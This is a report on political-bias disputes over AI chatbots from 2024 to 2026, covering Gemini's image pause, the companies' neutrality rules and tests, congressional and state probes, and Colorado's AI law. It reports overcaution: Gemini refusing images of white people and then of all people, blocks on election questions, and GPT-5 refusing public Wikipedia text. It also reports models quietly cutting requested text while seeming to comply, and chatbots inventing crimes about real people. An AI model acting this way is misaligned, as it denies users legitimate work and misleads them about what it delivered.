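| Robertson, in The Verge | "Racially diverse Nazis" | Possibly an overcorrection of older racial bias | Google, with some right-wing accounts criticised for conspiracy claims | Google's promised fix |
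| Platformer | A "pause" on "people pictures" | Rewritten requests | Companies trying to avoid bad publicity | Looser limits, more varied training data, personalised chatbots |

The articles describe the same main events but differ in which of Google's two faults they put first. Fox Business led with the refusals and never mentioned the Nazi soldiers or the record of stereotyping in image models. Robertson led with the soldiers and said little about refusals to draw white people. Someone who read only one of them would have learned about roughly half of what Raghavan admitted two days later. Fox Business cited Reuters when it wrote that Google would pause the feature after Gemini "refused to create images of White people", but the Reuters headline listed by the AI Incident Database gives the reason as "inaccuracies".

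An outlet's politics did not always predict its conclusions. Fortune, a business magazine, put "woke" in its headline, though in quotation marks. Platformer mocked "right-leaning culture warriors" but called for chatbots to refuse less, which many of those people also wanted.

Five articles are too few to measure the coverage, but *AI failure in the Google Gemini Controversy* (Nieto McAvoy and Kidd, 2025) is a systematic study of international reporting on the incident. It describes reactions ranging from indignation to enthusiasm, with some people praising Gemini for challenging the usual biases of algorithms. Nieto McAvoy and Kidd suggest that the failure can also be understood as "epistemic disobedience", a break with accepted ways of knowing the past. That interpretation is easier to accept for the image of a female pope than for the image of an Asian woman in a Nazi uniform.

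### Ideology or a badly tuned correction

Elon Musk called Gemini's errors "racist and anti-civilizational". Mike Solana argued in Pirate Wires that the story was about "what the AI was trained to do", not about an AI's mistakes. Some accounts went further and claimed there was a plot to remove white people from pictures, but nobody produced evidence of one.

The critics' case is stronger if it doesn't allege a deliberate plan. Gemini's errors ran in one direction, and a tester could have found them in minutes by asking for a pope or the Founding Fathers. Google had evidently worked hard to ensure variety in the images but had hardly tried to prevent too much of it. A workforce that leans one way politically could easily develop such a blind spot without anyone giving an order or finding the results odd. One commentator quoted by The Week (2024) blamed the company's culture, describing employees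 drawn by Google's potential "to help them execute their political program" and managers who mainly wanted not to be yelled at. Brin's explanation fits this account quite well, since what a company forgets to test depends partly on what its staff worry about.

One reply to the political explanation is that Google had commercial reasons to worry more about bias against women and minorities than about overcorrecting for it. Axios recalled that Google Photos had once labelled Black people as gorillas, and that image generators had drawn chief executives as uniformly white and male. A company would want to avoid repeating those scandals whatever its employees' politics, and OpenAI had adopted the same kind of prompt rewriting. Dave Willner, OpenAI's former head of trust and safety, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but took a lot of work, which Google's staff had probably not had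 the time or resources to do.

The pictures also fit badly with the idea that a political programme produced them. Images of non-white Nazis advance no progressive cause, and, as Robertson pointed out, a 19th-century Senate that includes Black and Native American women hides the discrimination that kept them out. Even the conservative columnist Douthat (2024), in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, raised the possibility that Google had simply programmed the system for racial diversity in stock images.

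The evidence suggests that the false pictures came from a badly tuned correction, although the policy behind it was deliberate. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* cites Google's technical paper on Gemini 1.5 as proof of intent. That paper can show only that Google shapes its models' answers on purpose, which Krawczyk had already said about the pictures. Showing that anyone wanted the founders drawn inaccurately would take other evidence, such as an instruction to do so or an internal test result that managers chose to ignore.

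The refusals are harder to explain away. When Fox's testers asked Gemini to celebrate white people's achievements, it replied that the media had "overwhelmingly favored White individuals" and that celebrating them risked "perpetuating that imbalance". Gemini used this political argument to deny one group what it had just offered another. The argument may have come from Gemini's training text rather than a Google rule, but the unequal treatment is slant either way. Raghavan came close to conceding this when he wrote that Google did not want Gemini "to refuse to create images of any particular group".

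### The pause and the return

Google first responded by making Gemini refuse more requests. On 21 February, Robertson found that Gemini would not draw Vikings for one of The Verge's reporters, or "an American president from the 1800s" for her. On a desktop computer, it also refused to draw Nazi-era German soldiers, but the mobile app still produced them with the original fault. The next day, Google paused all images of people.

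The pause stopped the false pictures, but it did not help people who had complained that Gemini wouldn't draw a white family, because Gemini now wouldn't draw any family. Amazon made the same choice with Alexa that September. Refusing everyone treats people equally, and it may be the only safe fix for a few days, but Google kept it up for six months.

Google began restoring images of people after 28 August 2024, when it introduced a new image model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini*, Google said it would offer them first to paying subscribers, in English, and to more users and languages "soon". Gemini would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. None of these limits addressed the problems from February. Google said it had made technical improvements, written clearer product principles, and improved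 its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It did not say whether Gemini still added variety to requests, or how it now recognised requests for historical images. The political argument continued after the images returned, and a federal order on AI purchasing later cited images like those from February.

Some objections would also remain if the images were more accurate. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) argues that users find it patronising when a company silently alters what they asked for, which applies to the dog walkers as much as to the Vikings. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis*, asked whether there is a right way for an AI to make fake pictures of Nazis.

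The public outcry clearly caused the pause, which came within about two days of the viral posts, and Raghavan thanked users for their feedback. It is less certain that the culture-war framing mattered, since pictures of non-white Nazis would have embarrassed Google even if every critic had called them a bug. The framing may help to explain how much Google switched off. A block on historical requests, which Google seems to have tried first, would have addressed the complaint about false historical pictures, but the charge that Gemini was biased against white people applied to every picture of a person. Another, simpler explanation is that the narrower block let some requests through, as the mobile app had shown, and a complete block was easier to enforce.

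## How AI companies rewrote their rules on political topics, 2024–2026

In May 2024, while Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people was still switched off, OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, which set out the rules it wanted its models to follow in text (OpenAI, 2024). The draft came out eight months before Donald Trump returned to office and provides a baseline for later changes.

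### OpenAI's two drafts

OpenAI's first draft was already permissive about politics. The company wanted its models to argue for almost any position on request. In one example, a user asks why Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer mentions the millions of deaths and then gives the case that some of his supporters made, while a refusal counts as a mistake. A model asked whether it prefers the current president or the former one should say that it tries not to pick sides and offer to discuss both. OpenAI marked a flat refusal to discuss the question as wrong. A model asked whether all lives matter should agree, and only if the conversation calls for it should it mention how opponents of Black Lives Matter have used the phrase.

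OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. When a model refused a request, OpenAI wanted it to do so in one sentence, without preaching.

OpenAI released a major revision of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the revision as a commitment to "intellectual freedom", under which people could discuss any idea with a model as long as it did not cause significant harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted much of the new text in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

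| Subject | May 2024 draft | February 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for one side | Models should generally do it, whatever the viewpoint | The same rule, as a default that users can override |
| Controversial topics | Describe the significant views and how much support each has | Adds that "no topic is off limits" outside the safety rules |
| Influencing users | "Don't try to change anyone's mind" | Never steer users towards an agenda of the model's own, including by refusing to engage |
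| Campaign material | No separate rule | General persuasion allowed, but not manipulation aimed at particular people or groups |
| Manner of refusing | One sentence, never preachy | Neutral and succinct |

Most of the revision restates the draft in stronger terms. OpenAI added the idea that a refusal can itself push a user towards a political view, much as ChatGPT's critics had argued since the poem about Trump. It also set a new limit, under which a model may write a speech attacking a politician but not, in OpenAI's example, a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Mowshowitz found this distinction strange, though he accepted that persuasion aimed at narrow groups on a large scale carries extra danger.

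Mowshowitz had a more serious objection to OpenAI's treatment of moral questions. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should not take a stance on euthanasia, but it should clearly condemn genocide and slavery as violations of fundamental human rights. Mowshowitz pointed out that whoever decides what counts as a fundamental right also decides which arguments the model treats as settled. Few people would dispute that genocide and slavery violate fundamental rights, but abortion would be much harder because both sides describe their position as a defence of rights.

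He also wondered whether the country's shifting political mood would change how OpenAI applied its rule on hateful content, even if the wording stayed the same. Such a change would not show up in a comparison of the two published texts.

### Why OpenAI changed the wording

Political pressure rose sharply between the two drafts. Trump won the November 2024 election, and the following January Meta relaxed its moderation of social media posts. In *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy; CES Shows Not Everything Needs AI*, Palazzolo describes asking Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, whether the company would do the same. Lehane pointed her to a new policy proposal, particularly its section on letting users personalise their AI tools.

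That proposal said models should be "politically unbiased by default", but OpenAI dropped the phrase from a new version posted on 13 January, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), which relays a report by TechCrunch. A spokesperson said OpenAI was streamlining the document and that other documents, including the Model Spec, already covered objectivity. The deletion shows that OpenAI was editing its public language about political bias a week before the inauguration. It is poor evidence that the company was abandoning neutrality, because it changed no model and the February revision kept objectivity as a default.

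The revised Spec appeared about three weeks after the inauguration. OpenAI attributed it to outside feedback, research and real-world use, including pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, OpenAI also told reporters that politics had played no part and that it only wanted to give users more control. TechRadar was sceptical because many people who had accused OpenAI of bias could now punish it.

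User annoyance is a plausible alternative explanation. The business magazine Success reported that the orange warnings ChatGPT attached to sensitive conversations, which OpenAI had also removed, often appeared for no good reason and irritated people. It named competition from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as a further motive. But DeepSeek was hardly winning users by refusing less about politics. When Dai and colleagues tested it later that year, it declined about 31 per cent of articles on topics sensitive in China, against 4.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. OpenAI could still have seen openness as a way to stand out.

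OpenAI's main rules on political requests predate Trump's return, so it cannot have been their source. OpenAI told its human reviewers in 2022 that ChatGPT should argue for fossil fuels when asked, and in 2024 it extended much the same approach to Stalin. Politics could more easily explain why OpenAI named the approach and made it central to an announcement in February 2025. The new administration would like the phrase "intellectual freedom", and Lehane had already cited personalisation when asked about Meta's move. But OpenAI had been promising customisation since 2023, and outsiders cannot easily test its denial.

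### How OpenAI tests for political bias

On 15 July 2025, OpenAI announced in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it was building new tests of political bias. It had held feedback sessions for several months with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. The White House issued its order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing eight days after the announcement, so the order cannot have started this work.

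OpenAI published the results in October. For each of 100 topics, its staff prepared five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative one says the country "is being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. The neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

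OpenAI's staff also prepared reference answers that they considered objective. The model GPT-5 thinking then graded each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, with 0 the best score. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the reference answers did not score zero, so these scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

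All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. They were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. This slant differs from the one in the 2023 screenshots, where ChatGPT refused one side. Here the models agree too readily with users who are already angry, and more so with users on the left.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses showed signs of bias. The company acknowledged that the figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a hundred dealt with politics, for example, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that 1 per cent of political responses showed signs of bias.

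OpenAI wrote the questions, the reference answers and the grading rules, then used one of its own models to grade its models, including the grader itself. It also said it wanted to use the evaluation in training as well as testing. A model trained towards a set of grading rules will tend to score better on them whether or not users would find it fairer. The questions also aren't closely matched, since "racist border militarization" and an "invasion" are different provocations. The test is therefore better at finding departures from OpenAI's idea of objectivity than at detecting unequal treatment of matching requests.

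### Anthropic's matched prompts

Anthropic tests unequal treatment more directly. Its November 2025 evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with both requests in a pair for the same kind of work but from opposing political perspectives. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence, and one pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess whether the two responses showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested had refused.

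| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic did not rank its own models first, which counts in its favour. It also released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. But the comparison may have helped Claude, because Anthropic ran it with its current system prompt, which told the model to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic warned that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

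To check the grader, Anthropic had other models grade part of the test. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. This makes the grading look consistent, though two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic also reported a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' even-handedness scores for the models. If that figure is based on one score for each of the six models, as the description suggests, the true correlation could lie between about 0.16 and 0.98.

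Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders therefore disagreed partly over whether a polite evasion is fair, and many chatbot users have complained about such evasions.

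Whether a model should volunteer opposing views is also debatable. Anthropic treats doing so as a sign of balance. In its early guidelines, OpenAI instead wanted the model to make the case for fossil fuels "without qualifiers". A user who asks for a persuasive essay may see an added paragraph for the other side as a partial refusal.

Anthropic's written aims also conflict. One of the traits it has trained models on since early 2024 is avoiding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. By November 2025, Anthropic also wanted Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms that each side would recognise and support. A model that took the older trait literally might refuse to write a persuasive essay and lose marks for it in Anthropic's test. Anthropic says it regularly revises its traits but did not say whether it had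 dropped this one.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that AI companies responded to the White House's July 2025 order by tuning their models against neutrality tests. The order may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed tests within the next four months, but it does not explain why they began working on neutrality. Anthropic had reported political bias results for each new model since February 2025, and had begun training for even-handedness a year before that. Commercial motives could also help explain the publication, because a table that ranks Claude above GPT-5 is good advertising regardless of who is president.

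### Meta, Llama 4 and Robby Starbuck

Meta accepted more of the critics' argument than its rivals did. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. OpenAI had denied favouring any group on purpose and avoided saying which side any bias favoured.

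Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 per cent of the questions it was asked on political topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3, released in December 2024. The company also said that refusals that treated two sides unequally had fallen below 1 per cent, and that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

These figures fit badly with Anthropic's results, in which Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate of the six models and scored 30 points below Grok on even-handedness. The two companies used different questions and probably counted refusals differently, so neither result disproves the other. But a customer comparing Llama 4 with Grok would have thought them similar after reading only Meta's announcement and far apart after reading only Anthropic's.

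The case for political influence is stronger for Meta than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's reported drop in refusals was between a model released just after Trump's election and one released five months after the election, and its explanation matched what conservatives had been saying. Meta had also just loosened its social media rules. Competition is still a possible cause, since xAI was marketing Grok as willing to answer and Meta chose to compare its model with Grok.

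Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias and false statements in its AI.

Meta's chatbot had invented a crime by Starbuck, not refused him anything, and chatbots have made the same kind of error about people with no political profile. Better checks on claims about real people would address that fault directly. Appointing a political activist to advise on bias makes sense mainly if the error came from hostility to conservatives, as Starbuck presented it. His framing therefore seems to have shaped the remedy, although Meta may simply have found the arrangement cheaper than a trial. The settlement announcement did not identify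 any change in what the chatbot would refuse.

### Google's limits on election questions

In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot would answer, and in 2024 it extended the limits to countries holding elections that year. Gemini referred users to Google Search for many questions about candidates and voting. In March 2025, after the American election, TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined basic questions about politicians that its main competitors answered.

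Google announced the original limits two months before the row over Gemini's pictures, so the row cannot have caused them. The company described them as a precaution, at a time when many people feared that chatbots would give voters false information. That fear created pressure for chatbots to refuse more questions. The row may have made Google more reluctant to lift the limits, because any answer about a candidate could have started another argument, but the company did not give that as a reason.

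Google's block also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest even-handedness score, but Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. Google probably applied its election limits through the chatbot's instructions or filters rather than the model's training. If so, the test would have missed them, and people using the Gemini app could get refusals that the score barely reflects.

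### The rules in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have now made objectivity a written default, but customers can change it. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI explained that a user can override objectivity only with an explicit instruction, while a model may adjust things like tone from context alone, because its factual stance shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". The company also pledged never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A few lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's politics overnight, as xAI's experience with Grok in 2025 had shown. OpenAI's pledge does not bind other businesses that build on its models.

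Anthropic put similar commitments into the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. By default, Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally keep its political opinions to itself. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults. Anthropic had said in November 2025 that these businesses don't have to follow its even-handedness standards, as long as they keep to its usage policy.

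The companies' written neutrality rules have not made their models' ordinary answers seem neutral to American readers. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 people rate responses from five companies' models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to questions taken from Reddit. On average, the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, while Grok's did not. This is compatible with Anthropic's high scores, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when a user simply asks a question.

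Stray and colleagues also criticise the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. That criticism is too harsh on Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Their complaint that the companies rely on machines to judge what people will find fair is harder to answer.

### Whether refusals fell, and when

Few outsiders have measured refusals on political topics over time, and their methods differ too much for the results to be combined into a single series. In February 2024 The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reported that chatbots had refused more than 40 per cent of its requests for posts on controversial subjects. Most of the chatbots would write posts in favour of letting transgender women compete in women's sports but not against it. These unequal refusals came a year after OpenAI had promised to do better and months before it published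 its first Model Spec.

Refusal rates were far lower in the Wikipedia test by Dai and colleagues, which ran from July to September 2025 and covered 421 social issues, mostly drawn from the research topics of the American pollster Pew Research Center. The rate fell from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 1.2 per cent for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. The researchers took this as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less.

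However, much of that fall has little to do with politics. Length was the stated reason for 69.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2 per cent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the refusal rate is roughly 1.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 per cent for GPT-5. The stated reasons are unreliable, so some of the "length" refusals may have been about content. But the results are at least as consistent with OpenAI fixing a quirk about long texts as with it relaxing its political rules.

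When GPT-5 refused, it was also more likely than its predecessor to cite content policy, unverified claims or legal risk. For example, it declined to repeat two articles that were already public on Wikipedia. It refused the one on the term "tech bro", which has a section on the industry's alignment with Trump, because the article made recent claims about real people that it could not verify. It refused the one on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the producer Harvey Weinstein, because the allegations might be defamatory.

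The refusal count leaves out responses in which a model seems to comply but changes or removes part of the text. Dai and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly did this. Such responses lower the refusal rate without giving users what they asked for, though users may find them more useful than a refusal or may not notice that anything is missing.

None of these measurements compares the same model family on the same questions before and after Trump's return. The Wikipedia test began five months after OpenAI's February revision, so it cannot show whether the revision reduced refusals. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the White House's order, almost certainly too soon for the order to have influenced its training much. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better in February 2025 than in May 2024, but it credited most of the gain to better training, not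 to the new rules. Meta's figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison and show refusals falling after the election, but Meta chose the questions and counted the refusals itself.

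## Investigations of chatbots and the fight over state AI laws, 2024–2026

While AI companies were rewriting their rules on political topics, Republican members of Congress and one Republican state attorney general were investigating them and demanding records and explanations. From late 2025, the federal government also attacked state laws that it blamed for slanted AI.

### Jordan's search for government pressure

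Representative Jim Jordan wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 2 March 2024, nine days after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. According to NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024), he wanted documents on whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech in AI. He also asked to interview Gemini's senior director of product and the director of Google's responsible innovation team.

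A year later Jordan wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft but not xAI. His stated purpose, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, was to inform new legislation, which is the usual legal basis for a congressional inquiry. He asked for five years of communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget called these requests subpoenas, but the committee called them letters, which, unlike subpoenas, are not legally binding.

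Jordan suspected that Biden officials had pushed companies to censor their models. An email in which an official mentioned "harmful bias" would not prove that the official had changed a chatbot, because companies had their own reasons to worry about bias after earlier scandals.

By March 2026 the House Judiciary Committee was investigating foreign regulators. Its *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reminded ten companies, now including xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with the European Commission and EU governments. Companies had already handed over thousands of documents. Jordan asked for records, so a company could comply without changing what its chatbot refused. The inquiry may still have made companies warier of discussing bias with officials.

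### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

In June 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the media and technology companies, published a test that asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Most put Trump last and one refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), which supported the investigation that followed.

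Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta on 9 July. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) called the ranking a "seemingly simple question". According to Particle.news' *Missouri AG Launches Probe Into AI Chatbots' Trump Antisemitism Rankings*, he relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law, and gave the companies until 23 July to produce records of how they select inputs, train their algorithms and design their models. The Jerusalem Post reported that he accused the companies of spreading "fake news" and called the rankings "censorship".

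Anyone ranking the presidents on this question has to decide how heavily to weigh a president's policy on Israel against, say, his remarks about Jewish voters, and no fact settles that. A consumer-protection law can punish a company for misdescribing its product, but a chatbot's unflattering opinion of a president doesn't misdescribe the product unless the company promised that the chatbot wouldn't give one. Bailey's best argument was that companies present chatbots as neutral sources of fact, but he would still have needed to show that the ranking was false or that the companies had rigged it.

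Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Bailey's complaint was the opposite of Jordan's. Jordan thought companies were censoring their models too much, while Bailey in effect wanted them to censor criticism of Trump. The companies could have satisfied Bailey most simply by refusing all such rankings, as Amazon did with Alexa's election answers. Neither Bailey's office nor the companies seem to have announced an outcome, and there is no sign that the letters changed any chatbot.

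### Senator Blackburn and Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, complained about a plainly false answer from Gemma, an open Google model intended for developers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in 2025, she questioned a Google representative about news articles, invented by Gemma, that linked the activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse. Starbuck, who had settled with Meta that August, was now suing Google too.

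Blackburn then found that Gemma had also invented a scandal about her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, it described an accusation involving a state trooper during a 1987 state senate campaign, Fortune (2025) reported. It also supplied links to fake news articles.

She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google shut down the model. Miller (2025), in *Senate Republican demands Google shut down AI model over false rape allegation*, reported the letter on 31 October and presented the case as Google's AI targeting conservatives. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, developers could still use Gemma through other software, and Google blamed people for misusing a model meant for developers.

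Google told Senator Marsha Blackburn that all language models "hallucinate", meaning they sometimes invent facts. In a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), she rejected this as an excuse and denied that removing Gemma from one website had solved the problem. She was right about the website, since the model had not changed.

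A single senator cannot compel a company to act, so Blackburn's influence came from publicity and her role in overseeing the industry. Given the timing, her letter very likely caused the removal. It is much less clear whether her accusation of bias mattered, because a false rape allegation against any senator would have embarrassed Google. Showing that Gemma was biased against conservatives would have required asking it the same questions about Democrats and comparing how often it invented crimes.

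### How Colorado's law became a "woke AI" law

Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at a school. Companies that built or used these systems had to disclose certain information and reduce the risk of discrimination, but the law had little to do with what chatbots refuse to write.

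Critics connected Colorado's law to "woke AI" because it defined discrimination to include unequal "impact" as well as unequal treatment. A hiring program can have an unequal impact without ever considering race, for instance by favouring applicants from certain postcodes. The critics argued that a company could only prevent such effects by distorting its model's answers. In his executive order against state AI laws, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump wrote that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). Westword reported that he also accused the law of embedding "ideological bias within models".

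Whether correcting for unequal impact makes a model less accurate depends on why its predictions differ between groups. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 10 per cent of applicants in one group will fail to repay a loan, and 20 per cent in another. If the second figure is too high because the bank has poor data on that group, correcting it makes the model more accurate. If both figures are right, approving the two groups at equal rates means accepting riskier borrowers from the second. The bank could do that without falsifying any predictions by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it would be treating applicants differently because of their group.

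The Justice Department later objected to that kind of unequal treatment. It also pointed out that the Colorado law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". That exemption gives some basis to the charge that the law was one-sided, but it doesn't show that the law required false answers, which Trump had suggested.

Colorado's own leaders also had doubts about the law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it reluctantly, and Attorney General Phil Weiser conceded that it had much room for improvement, according to KUNC (2025). In August 2025, state lawmakers delayed its start until 30 June 2026.

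### The executive order and the lawsuit

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump's order relied on indirect pressure. According to Holland & Knight (2025), the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal funding. It also directed the Commerce Department to review state AI laws and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when such laws conflict with federal consumer protection law. The Commerce Department had not published its review as of late April 2026, according to Jenner & Block (2026).

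Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026), the company argued that an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment and that the state was forcing developers to build its preferred views into their products.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination in favour of diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion (Justice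 Department, 2026). Critics had first made this accusation about chatbots and AI-generated pictures, and Dhillon applied it to hiring and lending software.

The court never ruled on these arguments. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement, with Weiser's agreement, because legislators were already rewriting the law. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, which had bipartisan support. It requires companies to be open about automated systems that materially influence important decisions, and it gives consumers certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

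Colorado thus removed the part of the law that the administration had attacked most strongly. However, LexBlog notes that the effort to amend the law began long before Trump's order, since Polis had asked for revisions when he signed it in 2024. Polis had also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The federal campaign may have influenced what legislators dropped, especially with a lawsuit pending and funding at risk, but Polis already disliked the law and could have pushed for much the same result without that pressure.

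The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the suspension of enforcement also covers it and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, according to LawFuel. xAI does not have to file that request until Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on those rules for 26 October. In November, voters elected Jena Griswold as the next attorney general, so she will probably take over the case.

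### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and on the premise that consumers expect AI companies to aim for the best answer they can give. A company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving consumers, even if a state law requires this. The FTC concluded that such a law is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it although Congress never expressly said so. A company might avoid the charge by prominently disclosing its aims.

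This theory could apply to refusals as well as lending decisions. Spencer Fane notes that the FTC would not object to ordinary hallucinations, or to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. But a developer might be at risk if a rule it had hidden made its chatbot refuse to write a lawful joke about one group but write the same joke about another. A company that publishes its rules, as OpenAI does, would be easier to defend.

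The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) objected on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Weiser. They argued that no model is neutral to begin with, because developers shape it at every stage, and that correcting unlawful bias does not make a model less accurate. They pointed out that the Justice Department itself had settled with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded American workers. They noted that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law.

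The attorneys general have a strong argument about preemption, but they go too far when they suggest that correcting bias never reduces accuracy. In the loan example, it would do so if a company changed accurate predictions to make two groups look alike. The Justice Department's settlement concerned outright exclusion, which is easier to condemn than an unintended difference in results.

Sayyed (2026) took a position between the two in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by the think tank TechFreedom. He agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had unexpected aims, but he thought parts of the proposal departed significantly from the FTC's usual way of judging deception.

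### The Blaze complaint against Anthropic

In June 2026 a conservative columnist accused Anthropic of denying its tools to a lawful group, the Heartland Institute, because of the group's views. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, published by Blaze Media, called this a "real-world example of AI-era censorship" and compared it with social media companies suppressing conservatives. The institute is a think tank best known for disputing mainstream climate science.

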